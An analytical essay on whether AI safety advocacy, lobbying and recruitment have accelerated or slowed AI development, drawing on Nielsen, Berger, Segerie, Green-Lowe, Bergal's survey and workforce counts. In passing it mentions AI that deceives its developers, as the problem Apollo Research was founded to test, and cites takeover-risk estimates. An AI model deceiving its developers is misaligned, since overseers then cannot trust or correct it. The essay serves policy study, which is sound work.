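# Does AI safety advocacy slow AI development or speed it up?

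## The question and where it came from

AI safety advocacy is public argument, lobbying, writing and recruitment meant to get people to act on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Most advocates want development to become safer, slower or both. Some critics, including people who share the worry, think the warnings have had the opposite effect by drawing talented people and a lot of money into building more capable AI.

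The physicist Michael Nielsen argued in a few tweets in January 2021 that, as far as he could tell, talking about the risk from AI had clearly increased it. The tweets survive as quotations in Issawiki's *Unintended consequences of AI safety advocacy argument against AI safety*. He asked whether any intervention had yet clearly reduced the risk. Many of the most talented people he knew who were building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work) "seem to have gotten interested in part due to AI safety arguments", and he named the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an influence. Nielsen thought this had probably sped up progress toward AGI and had done little to make such systems safer.

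This was a hedged report about Nielsen's acquaintances. He could see that they partly credited safety arguments for their interest, but he had to infer that they would otherwise have done something else and that AI would have advanced more slowly without them.

Six months later Alexander Berger repeated the charge to a larger audience in *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, a podcast episode from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Berger was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much work on AI risk, though he ran its global health side. He made a stronger claim than the tweets had. As Berger told it, Nielsen thought that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' worry about AI was to cause the creation of the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the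 most good.) Berger added that he was not saying Nielsen was necessarily right, or that faster progress was clearly bad from the standpoint of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparable.

Berger was interested in the general pattern, in which well-meaning people draw attention to a danger and make it worse. Suppose that one in every thousand people who start thinking about humanity's vast future decides to prevent it, and that ending the world is a thousand times easier than protecting it. Spreading the concern could then do net harm even though nearly everyone who spreads it means well. Berger had not seen effective altruists grapple much with that possibility. He now runs the whole foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) quotes him as saying that its early AI bets have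 "aged really well", but that remark is about the foundation's grants and doesn't answer the question he raised in 2021.

Others have since made the claim without hedging. Salon (2024) published the claim that the "doomers" had done more to accelerate AGI than the people who openly want to accelerate it, and Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argued that activists had only ever sped AI up. Some insiders partly agree. When *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked safety experts what the movement had got wrong, a recurring answer was its support for the leading AI companies and the race that followed, although the experts reached no consensus. Advocates also get blamed for slowing AI down. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, holds a "Doomer Industrial Complex" responsible for the public's dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia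 Inquirer (2026).

### Kinds of work, kinds of advocacy

Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research is work meant to make AI systems do what people intend, or to detect and limit the harm they could do. Both definitions depend on the purpose of the work, so a project can count as safety research and still make AI more capable.

In practice the two groups mix. Scott Alexander, writing on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022, asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one happy "fossil fuel community" that goes to the same parties. He thought AI already worked that way, with two of the biggest safety teams inside DeepMind and OpenAI. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, is harsher. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that researchers in alignment (the part of safety research that tries to make systems pursue the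 goals people intend) did so much to advance capabilities that the distinction has lost most of its meaning. It is still useful for describing what people set out to do, but is a poor guide to what they achieved.

Different kinds of advocacy also have different audiences. Lobbyists talk to legislators and officials, while people who issue public warnings talk to everybody, as Geoffrey Hinton did when he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risk. He has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, Fortune (2026) reports. His listeners included voters who might want a law, as well as students and investors who might want a part in something so powerful.

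Capacity-building is the part of safety advocacy that recruits and trains people through courses, fellowships, student groups and career advice. Asya Bergal writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that her team at Coefficient Giving gave more than $150 million in 2025 to recipients such as the research-training programme MATS, the course provider BlueDot Impact and several university groups.

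There is no reason to expect one answer for all of these. A lobbyist who wins a reporting requirement changes the law without sending anyone to work at an AI company, whereas a fellowship may send dozens. Capacity-building programmes also differ from one another. In the discussion under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one commenter proposed judging each programme by where it puts people. The commenter expected programmes to be predictably bad if they mostly move people into places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI, and predictably good if they put people where their main incentive is to help the rest of the world understand what is going on.

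### Three routes from a warning to an effect

One way advocacy could slow AI development is through government. Advocates' warnings persuade voters or legislators, and the resulting law makes developers test more, wait longer or give up a training run, so capabilities improve more slowly than they would have. If this effect were strong, the sponsors of AI laws would give the advocates' arguments as their reasons, and companies would cite those laws when they postponed or cancelled models. Measured capabilities would also fall below their earlier trend, including in countries without such laws. Alexander thought the biggest problem with regulation was that American rules do not bind China. A law that requires only paperwork could show that advocates have political influence without slowing development.

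Warnings also reach people who are choosing a career. Some of them train in safety research and take jobs at companies, non-profit organisations or government institutes. If they then find a method that works, and developers adopt it, AI systems become less likely to do harm. Evidence of this would include safety researchers who say that a book or programme changed their plans, their techniques in released products, and fewer serious failures than one would expect from systems of that ability. Hiring is easy to count, but the reduction in danger is very hard to observe. Berger doubted that anyone could observe it at all for the worst dangers. He said that nobody ever observes the base rate of existential risk, so the question of how much anyone is reducing it felt "quite irresolvable".

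The third route is through people whom the warnings attract to AI development. A warning that AI could soon end the world also implies that AI could soon be immensely powerful, and some people who hear it want to build it. They may be motivated by profit, curiosity, or a belief that careful people should be the ones in control of it. They take jobs working on AI capabilities, found companies (as happened with OpenAI and Anthropic), or invest, and the added talent and money speed up progress. Anthropic's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whom The Philadelphia Inquirer counts among the safety movement's most influential donors.

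If that route were strong, the founders and top researchers of the leading AI companies (chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) would trace their interest in AI to safety arguments. Safety-minded donors would have paid for the early work when ordinary investors would not. And these companies would have made the important advances well before anyone else was close. The size of that lead matters most, because if a rival was a month behind, the founders' motives brought the advance forward by only about a month.

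Each of these routes begins with a warning that persuades somebody, so proof that warnings persuade people cannot settle the dispute among the three accounts. The disagreement is over what the persuaded people did next and how much of it would have happened anyway. All three effects could also occur together, since the same book could influence a senator, a safety researcher and a founder.

### What would have happened anyway

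The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a computer science graduate reads a book about the dangers of AI, finishes a safety course and accepts a job at a leading AI company, where she helps train larger models. Some of that work might have been done without the book or the course, so not all of it necessarily counts as acceleration caused by the people who wrote the book and taught the course.

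But if she had turned the job down, the company would have hired the runner-up. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done a person's job in their place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the runner-up would have done nine-tenths as much. By taking the job, she then adds only a tenth of her output to the company's progress. Suppose also that she had an even chance of going into AI without hearing a warning. The expected effect of the warning is then half of that tenth, or a twentieth of her output.

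That effect looks small, but it depends on the runner-up leaving the industry. If he takes an equally productive job at a rival company that would otherwise have stayed empty, the industry gains a full worker, and the expected effect of the warning rises from a twentieth of her output to half of it. The answer can therefore differ tenfold depending on whether AI companies are short of jobs or short of people to fill them.

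80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that high salaries and fast hiring suggest talent is a substantial bottleneck, so more available workers means more work gets done. It also treats a job offer as some evidence that the recipient would do the job better than the next candidate. The guide says replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given much weight, and adds that under common-sense morality, it is wrong to do harmful work even if somebody else would do it instead.

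Whatever discount is right has to apply to safety jobs as well, because other applicants could have filled those too. It is inconsistent to dismiss the graduate's capabilities work because someone else would have done it, and then credit a safety researcher with every paper he publishes.

The same reasoning extends to companies and ideas, except that someone else would usually have come up with an idea eventually, so the counterfactual effect is how much sooner it arrived. Estimates of that difference are mostly guesswork. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj, an effective altruist since about 2013, argues that people with safety concerns supplied several of the essential ingredients of today's AI. He admits that all of it might have happened anyway, but doubts that anyone else was about to spend millions of dollars on training language models.

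### Why speed and safety need separate measures

The graduate could instead take a job at the same company making models follow instructions more reliably. A model that does what its users ask is less likely to do something they would hate. It is also a better product, so more people buy it and build on it, and the company has more to spend on the next model. 80,000 Hours makes this point about alignment research in general. It guesses that much of this research reduces risk on balance even when it speeds up the field, but acknowledges that people argue a great deal about which pieces have done so.

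Her work would thus affect both speed, meaning how fast AI capabilities improve, and safety, meaning how likely the resulting systems are to do serious harm. The question of whether advocacy slows AI down is only about speed, so we could answer it without knowing whether advocacy has done good.

Slowing AI development and reducing its risks often don't go together. Alexander pointed out that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt the ones that respond to shame, and might let developers who cared less about safety take the lead. Progress would be slower and possibly more dangerous. Conversely, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that an unusually responsible company might reduce risk by moving faster and staying ahead of careless rivals. It also says that if research stalls while the world's computing power keeps growing, a later burst of progress could be more abrupt than steady progress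 would have been, leaving people less time to adapt.

Arguments of this last kind are convenient for anyone who wants to build AI now, and Ngo finds them "extremely slippery". He thinks safety-minded people used them to defend speeding up whichever ingredient of progress they were working on. Although his essay is an indictment, he does not say he is confident that the acceleration was bad for the world. Berger's second reservation was much the same.

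One way to combine the two measures is to ask which kind of technology is advancing faster. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes the idea, named in a 2002 paper by Bostrom, as holding back dangerous technologies while accelerating those that enhance safety. Nielsen's 2021 complaint fits this idea, since he thought advocacy had advanced capabilities and left safety roughly where it was.

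Nielsen has since become more pessimistic, partly because he now separates control of an AI system from the safety of humanity. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. Stronger arms help up to a point, but a swimmer who trains nothing else eventually gets worse at swimming. A perfectly controlled system could still give its owner the means to make a terrible weapon, and techniques that keep consumer products well behaved also bring more powerful systems closer. Nielsen grants that alignment researchers reduce certain kinds of risk, but he believes that many of those at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something about as bad, more likely. He says he desperately hopes he is wrong. His complaint in 2021 was about the people whom safety arguments drew into building AGI, but by 2025 it also covered much of the safety research.

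## The case that advocacy leads to laws and slower development

### Why advocates once left the companies alone

Before 2023, many people who feared advanced AI made no effort to slow it down. In 2022, Scott Alexander compared them to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Shell work on "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace works on "fossil fuel safety", and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. Readers often asked him why AI safety people didn't act more like real environmentalists. He thought this was a great question, but still favoured cooperating with AI companies.

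Alexander's reasons were mostly tactical. AI companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models, and a hostile campaign might end both. Safety research also depended on recruiting AI researchers, who generally like AI research and might come to see advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Friendly companies might also agree to stopgaps. Alexander knew of a team trying to get them to adopt a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, sometimes said he might slow down as superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) approached. Alexander also argued that shaming would mostly slow the companies that cared about safety. Using made-up dates, he asked whether readers would rather have OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook build it in 2044.

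That last reason applies much more to shame than to law, because a law also binds companies that feel no shame. Alexander knew this and thought regulation had effectively stopped genetically modified crops in Europe and nuclear power in America. But China remained his main objection, and when he asked AI policy people what the plan was, they told him somebody else was probably working on it.

His view has since changed considerably. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he "nervously but committedly" supports more activism for a pause. He thinks AI is now a big enough political issue that extra campaigning does more good than harm, provided it comes from outside a few existing groups that he distrusts. A month later, in *Introducing Plan A*, he backed a scenario he had helped write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China track nearly all advanced chips to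 licensed data centres and audit each other's centres. Companies keep training models, but under a limit on capabilities that the two governments raise together. This is a form of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI improves without stopping development. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, summarising a podcast interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development instead of a race.

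### Political will as the bottleneck

Plan A needs political will from governments. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that this will is now the main thing missing.

Segerie starts with precautions that companies could take today but don't. The organisation SaferAI rates how well AI companies manage risk, and the best overall score he cites is Anthropic's, at 35%. A company that copied the best practices found anywhere in the industry would have scored 59%. Closing that 24-point gap would take no new ideas, since some company already does each of those things. No company was doing what would earn the other 41 points, so the scores don't show whether those require research or just willingness. Segerie also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who used to think that preventing misaligned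 AI would take brilliant new insights. Shlegeris now thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of those measures companies have the time or appetite to adopt.

On this account, competition keeps companies from taking precautions unless somebody enforces them, because each precaution takes time or money while rivals keep moving. Enforcement in turn depends on officials who believe in the danger. Segerie estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 people with the most influence over policy worldwide have never talked seriously with anyone about AI causing a catastrophe. He bases this on his impression from two years of meetings, and he admits that he has a stake in it because his organisation does the kind of work he wants more of.

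Some of Segerie's supporting evidence is easier to check. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Segerie's team also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance and found the word "takeover" in only one. A commenter then had a language model search for the idea instead of the word, and it found 108 submissions, or 7%, that raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie agreed that his search had been too narrow, but when he reread the most likely submissions, he found only about nine that mentioned extinction or humanity permanently losing power.

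About 40 members of the US Congress had spoken publicly about AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful at the start of 2023. Segerie says the number doubles roughly every five and a half months, which can't be true of the whole period. Going from five members to 40 takes three doublings, or one every 14 months over about three and a half years. That is still fast growth, though he places these members on the lower rungs of his ladder (aware of the problem, or convinced of it) and counts only about three who push for safety even when it does them some harm.

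Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, has estimated how the risk of an AI takeover would change with more political will. He put the risk at about 45% with roughly today's effort, where perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to implement safety measures, and at about 7% with a strong international agreement, real enforcement and a slowdown. He has since said that he expects a significantly smaller reduction, and Segerie now gives Greenblatt's figures as about 45% and 19%. The estimated reduction in risk has therefore fallen from five-sixths to a little more than half.

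These figures are one careful person's judgements, not measurements, since no one has observed a takeover or a world with such an agreement. The favourable figure also assumes that governments carry out a difficult plan nearly perfectly. The figures cover what an agreement might achieve, but not how likely advocacy is to produce one.

Persuasion seems to work slowly. Segerie cites research on deep canvassing, in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that one half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. His best example of success is from Canada, where one employee of the campaign group ControlAI assembled a cross-party group of MPs who signed a public statement, which led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence.

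Events may persuade politicians faster than advocacy does. Segerie partly concedes that Anthropic's Mythos model and the company's subsequent White House meeting did more for political awareness of cyber risk than all civil society organisations combined. But in his own meetings, officials worried only about hacking, and some asked whether it was just hype. He takes this as a reason to explain the risks before the next crisis. It is also a reason to be careful about crediting advocates with what governments do after a crisis.

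### The case for hiring lobbyists

If political will is what's missing, the AI safety movement has too few advocates relative to researchers. Segerie reports about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in US AI safety and would prefer a ratio of one to one, or even three advocates per researcher.

The figure comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group in Washington. In a series of posts in 2025, he counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages to sort people by job title, and split the time of managers who did both kinds of work. He did not publish the list. The count covers only governance, meaning work on rules and institutions, so it excludes the many technical safety researchers. It also excludes the Center's own ten staff, whom he expected to lose their jobs because most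 of the field's institutional donors had declined to fund them. Including them lowers the ratio of researchers to advocates to about 3.1. When he allowed for researchers who also do some lobbying, he got almost 3.

Green-Lowe bases his argument for changing the ratio on a formula in which the value of governance work is the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of the advocacy behind them, so excellent ideas that nobody promotes are worth nothing. If the formula is taken literally, and quality and power each rise in proportion to staff, the product is highest when staff are split evenly between research and advocacy. Dividing the roughly 258 people in his count equally would raise it by nearly half. To justify having more advocates than researchers, one also has to believe that further research adds less than the research already done. Green-Lowe believes this, and thinks the field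 has a stock of proposals that nobody is promoting.

Policy proposals need selling because legislators' staff have little time. Green-Lowe imagines a congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year on six policy areas, each with 20 topics, each with 25 competing proposals. That leaves one hour a year for each proposal, much of it lost to interruptions. A staffer with no technical background won't get through a paper on AI governance in that time, but might remember a conversation.

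He thinks good, affordable technical safety methods will mostly spread by themselves, because engineers want their systems to be reliable. Rules don't spread that way, because a company that releases a risky model keeps the profits while everyone shares the danger. He therefore wants a law requiring developers to consult at least one other party, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before they deploy a billion-dollar model.

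It is less clear that Green-Lowe's preferred law would slow development. He defends it partly on the grounds that it would cost the whole industry only about $1 billion a year, or less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. If the burden is that small, the law would hardly delay developers except when a model fails a check. It would also take years to come into force. He estimated that a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support might have taken effect by October 2027, but that 2030 was more realistic because that support did not exist.

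### When safety research makes things worse

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) On this argument, safety research without regulation can actively raise the risk. It has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve their AI faster than companies with less capable AI.
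2. Cautious companies, which hold themselves to higher safety standards, advance more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to kill everyone.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies will adopt more of the standards that come out of safety research than reckless companies will.

If researchers showed that models needed another round of testing, cautious companies would add it and slow down, while reckless ones would carry on. The reckless companies would pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to build the next ones, so a small lead would grow. A reckless company would then be more likely to be in front when AI becomes truly dangerous. If a law made every company run the test, none would gain by skipping it, and development as a whole would slow. This argument for regulation rests on the same worry that Alexander raised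 earlier about shaming companies.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on the size of the effects they describe. Suppose a cautious and a reckless company are equally likely to lead, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the cautious one leads and 30% if the reckless one does. The overall risk is 20%. A new safeguard halves the cautious company's risk to 5% but slows the company down. If the company's chance of leading drops from 50% to 45%, the overall risk falls to just under 19%. If it drops to 30%, the overall risk rises to 22.5%. With these invented numbers, the safeguard raises the overall risk only if it pushes the cautious company's chance of leading below 40%.

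The argument therefore depends heavily on its second premise, which the post's author calls "perhaps the weakest", and that seems right. The author's best evidence is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, after which the government designated the company a supply-chain risk and federal contractors could not use its products. Caution did hurt Anthropic in this case, but the harm came from a contract dispute, not from adopting a safety technique. Safety techniques vary a lot in how much they burden a developer, and some improve the product. The author also grants that the top companies have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety, which would be surprising if caution were a serious handicap. Anthropic had the best of SaferAI's scores, and its models were the ones that caught governments' attention in 2026.

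The fourth premise conflicts with the view of Green-Lowe, who wants more lobbying just as much but expects companies to adopt most good technical ideas soon after someone invents them. Which view is right probably depends on how much an idea costs to adopt. Segerie gives an intermediate case. More than a year after Anthropic published a method for blocking dangerous requests, nobody had released a ready-made version, and he suspects that each company's safety team has to rebuild it. He wants engineers to write a shared version that Chinese companies or France's Mistral could plug in. Reckless companies might then adopt it too, without any law. The four-premise argument is therefore strongest for expensive safeguards that customers don't notice, such as long delays for testing, and weak as a complaint about safety research in general.

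### Would a campaign backfire?

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that for a decade donors paid for efforts to persuade elite institutions. Advocates have now begun to address the public as well. ControlAI, for example, sponsored a SciShow episode on YouTube that drew 1.8 million views.

Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), thinks building a mass movement for AI safety is a serious mistake. He argues that politicians respond to public anger about AI because it looks spontaneous, and that once opponents can trace some of it to safety funders, they will dismiss all of it as manufactured. Respectable experts will also be blamed for what protesters do, particularly if the same donors fund both. A mass movement also needs simple, lasting demands, whereas useful AI policy keeps changing. If activists had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model,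 their demand would have become unworkable within a couple of years. Leicht expects a movement without a stable goal to drift into general hostility to technology companies.

Green-Lowe replies that companies will fight any serious rule whenever it appears, so advocates who wait only postpone the opposition. He thinks advocates can avoid partisanship by getting sponsors from both parties for each bill, and that about four hours of training per person is enough to stop them sounding like members of one party. Segerie adds that AI policy is already partisan, so silence won't keep it neutral. By his count, 39 members of Congress had spoken publicly about AGI or loss of control as of mid-2026, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, which gives the optimists some support. This is good evidence that the subject is not yet tied to one party. It is weaker evidence about what would happen under a large,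 visible campaign, and Leicht objects much more to movement-building than to quiet meetings with officials.

It is harder to know what the public would campaign for. American voters already dislike AI, and in an NBC News poll cited in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, their net opinion of it was worse than that of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. But they worry about jobs, surveillance and cyberattacks, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that leading with extinction will not build the movement that advocates need. A policy advocate commenting on Segerie's post described a randomised trial by Social Change Lab that tested messages about eleven harms on about 3,500 participants. Extinction resonated least. Job loss, which people raise first when asked, was among the weakest at getting them to act. Reading about AI in warfare made participants more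 worried about extinction than reading about extinction did. Advocates can evidently raise concern about extinction by talking about other harms, but a voter who joins over jobs may be satisfied by a law about jobs.

Other critics worry that advocacy will succeed in producing laws, but bad ones. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, thinks that acting hastily would lock in bad rules, and he doesn't trust the US government to write them. Segerie traces their disagreement to how likely they think disaster is. If the chance of a takeover is about 50%, a clumsy law is worth accepting, but at Ball's much lower odds it may not be. Alexander, whose estimate of about 20% falls in between, shares some of Ball's worry. One bad outcome he lists in *My AI Opinions* is a poorly designed pause that defuses public anger about AI without really slowing its development.

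## The case that advocacy builds a safety workforce

A law that requires safety testing does little good if hardly anyone knows how to run the tests. Asya Bergal, whose team at Coefficient Giving funds much of the recruitment in AI safety, argued in March 2026 that finding and training people for this work is badly underrated. She thinks many people now taking jobs at safety organisations would do more good by starting or joining projects that recruit others.

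### The multiplier argument

Suppose a safety researcher spends a little of her time persuading an equally talented friend to work on safety for the rest of his career. She loses a little of her own output and gains nearly all of his, so her lifetime contribution almost doubles. Bergal calls this the naive case for recruitment and says it assumes that the researcher's own work is not so valuable that she should spend all her time on it, and that equally talented people are reasonably easy to persuade. Most of Bergal's evidence is about the second assumption.

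The argument also assumes that the friend's new job is more useful than his old one. A commenter on Bergal's post asked why somebody with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch to AI. For the argument to hold, someone must be willing to employ the friend, he must not drift into making AI more capable, and his work must reduce the danger. Another commenter called most current alignment work useless, though he thought the same of most work in any field.

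The friend must also be someone who would not have gone into safety anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of them has 30 working years left and the researcher spends one of hers recruiting him. If he would never have come otherwise, safety work gains a net 29 years. If he would have come on his own three years later, it gains a net two, which is a decent result for a year's work but far from a doubling.

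Bergal asked several people how they came to work on AI risk, and their answers include both kinds of case. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street. A careers call with 80,000 Hours helped change his mind, partly by connecting him with people already working on safety. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, guesses that knowing other Oxford students who thought about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner.

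A single recruit can go on to found a safety organisation, as Marius Hobbhahn did. In his first week at university in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI. He went on to study machine learning to prepare for safety work, and in 2022 he won a grant to do safety research alongside his doctorate. He paused the doctorate in early 2023 to join the training programme MATS. There he concluded that the biggest problem was AI that deceives its developers and that nobody was building tests for it, so he founded Apollo Research to build them. He says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

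He also credits the grant, the people who nudged him towards safety, those who encouraged him to start Apollo, and its first donors. Apollo may well have needed all of them, but if each donor and programme claimed it as its own achievement, Apollo would be counted several times. Bergal says she cherry-picked these stories to some extent, so they don't show how often such things happen.

### What the funder's survey found

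Her team has better evidence from two surveys, in 2020 and 2023. The second had 329 respondents who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff at policy and technical organisations, and promising early-career people. In one open-ended question, respondents listed the four most important influences on their current career path, which could include personal ones such as a partner.

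Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Her staff sorted the answers into groups, and these are the most common ones along with a few others of interest:

| Influence | Respondents | Share of 329 |
|---|---:|---:|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
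| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Yudkowsky has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, yet more than twice as many people named a student group as named him. Bergal speculates that people who have been reading about the subject in a detached way start to seriously consider a career change when they meet others at the same stage of their careers.

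Much of this influence began with other causes. Singer is best known for writing about animals and global poverty, and many of the student groups were effective altruism groups that discussed AI among other causes. The survey therefore partly reflects the influence of a broader movement that steered its members towards AI. Bergal thinks more newcomers have encountered AI safety directly since 2023.

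### Who the survey leaves out

Bergal's team surveyed people who already worked on catastrophic risk or probably would, so the survey is nearly useless for comparing recruitment into safety with recruitment into capabilities research. One student group might persuade ten members to take safety jobs and ten others to build more powerful models. Another might persuade ten members to take safety jobs and have no effect on anyone else. Each group would supply ten respondents who said it had changed their lives. To tell the groups apart, researchers would have to find out where everyone who joined ended up, as some fellowships do with their alumni.

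The other problems are milder. The team found some respondents through organisations that do recruitment, and it was asking about programmes it had funded itself. Bergal says both may have skewed the answers and that her team tries to correct for them. It's also hard for people to know what they would have done otherwise. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, calls a grant and a fellowship very important to his career, but he says he would probably have ended up in AI governance regardless. A survey that counts influences can't distinguish him from someone who would have worked in another field without that support.

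The answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022, before chatbots made AI widely discussed. MATS had barely started, which helps explain why only six people named it. A student today may hear about AI risk from the news long before any group reaches her, so the group probably deserves less of the credit if she goes into safety. Bergal makes a similar point about harm, arguing in reply to a commenter that so much money and interest now flow into AI from elsewhere that recruitment can do much less to speed it up than it once could. That seems right, but the benefits of recruitment should be discounted somewhat for the same reason.

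Even so, the survey is decent evidence against the idea that careers are too chaotic to influence deliberately. A quarter of respondents named a student group without being offered it as an answer, and biased sampling is unlikely to explain all of those answers.

### How many people work on safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff work in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. McAleese's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. He listed every organisation he could find, looked at its team page, LinkedIn profile and publications, and made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at how many staff it had. His technical total includes an estimated 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 19 at Hobbhahn's Apollo.

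The total is probably too low. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and McAleese agrees that he may have missed many company staff who work on safety some of the time. Another commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the current count might miss a third to a half of the field. Governments employ some of the people he did find. The largest entry on the non-technical list is the European AI Office, which has 50 staff because the European Union decided to regulate AI.

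McAleese estimates that the technical workforce grows by 21% a year, but this figure is unreliable. For simplicity, he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, which inflates the early numbers and makes growth look too slow. For example, he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. His separate totals for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of about 26% a year, but the 2025 total includes more organisations, which makes growth look too fast.

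Either rate may be lower than the growth rate of capabilities research, which a commenter using another dataset put at 30% to 40% a year. If so, the number of safety researchers is growing while their share of the people working on AI shrinks. Recruitment could still have helped, since the share might otherwise have fallen faster. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated how AI companies divide their staff and concluded that the people focused on safety might be few enough to fit on a single transatlantic flight.

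These counts also allow a crude estimate of what recruitment costs. At McAleese's growth rates, the field was adding roughly 220 people a year by 2025, when Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million. Even if its grants caused all of that growth, the team spent nearly $700,000 per additional person. The real cost may be much lower, because the count misses people and the grants also pay for research and for training whose effects come later. A recruit who works on safety for 30 years could easily be worth the money.

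A recruit may not have 30 years. A commenter under Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of the people who start in the next year will never become as good at research as AI systems. In reply to a similar worry, Bergal said that people often do useful work within a year of getting involved. That answers the worry well for someone who joins a policy campaign or an existing research team, but less well for a student about to begin a doctorate.

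*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, found no reliable headcount for 2026, but it gives an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships that year. That is about twice the size of the whole field in McAleese's count. If four-fifths of them stayed, as alumni figures from some programmes suggest, the field would more than double in a year. Some people complete more than one fellowship, and the field is surely bigger than McAleese found, but it's still hard to see where that many new researchers could find jobs.

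### Too few jobs for the recruits

Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, complained that every new role on the organisation's job board seems to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials. It seemed to him that the field already had enough talent. He asked why organisations that have money and call the next five to ten years vital don't create more jobs. He said that technology companies that urgently needed staff during the pandemic hired quickly and trained people who weren't perfect fits.

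The manager of the job board replied that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the skills or field knowledge a role requires. He added that an organisation may need more people but lack the managers to absorb them. Nick answered that funders should then pay for middle managers and training. This is a reasonable response, and it changes the advice, because if managers are the constraint, telling thousands more graduates that the world needs them will mostly increase the number of people waiting for jobs.

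Employers describe the constraint similarly. John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They told him a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of the work drops, so organisations look for people who need little supervision. A recommendation from a trusted colleague counts for more than credentials, interviews or even publications, which makes it hard for outsiders to get in. Employers also expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it.

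The interviews were few and mostly about technical research, but METR's experience is consistent with them. METR, a non-profit that tests what new AI models can do, offers salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that she wants the team to be many times larger and that talent, not money, is the obstacle, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). McAleese put METR's staff at 31 in September 2025, and by August 2026 it had 35.

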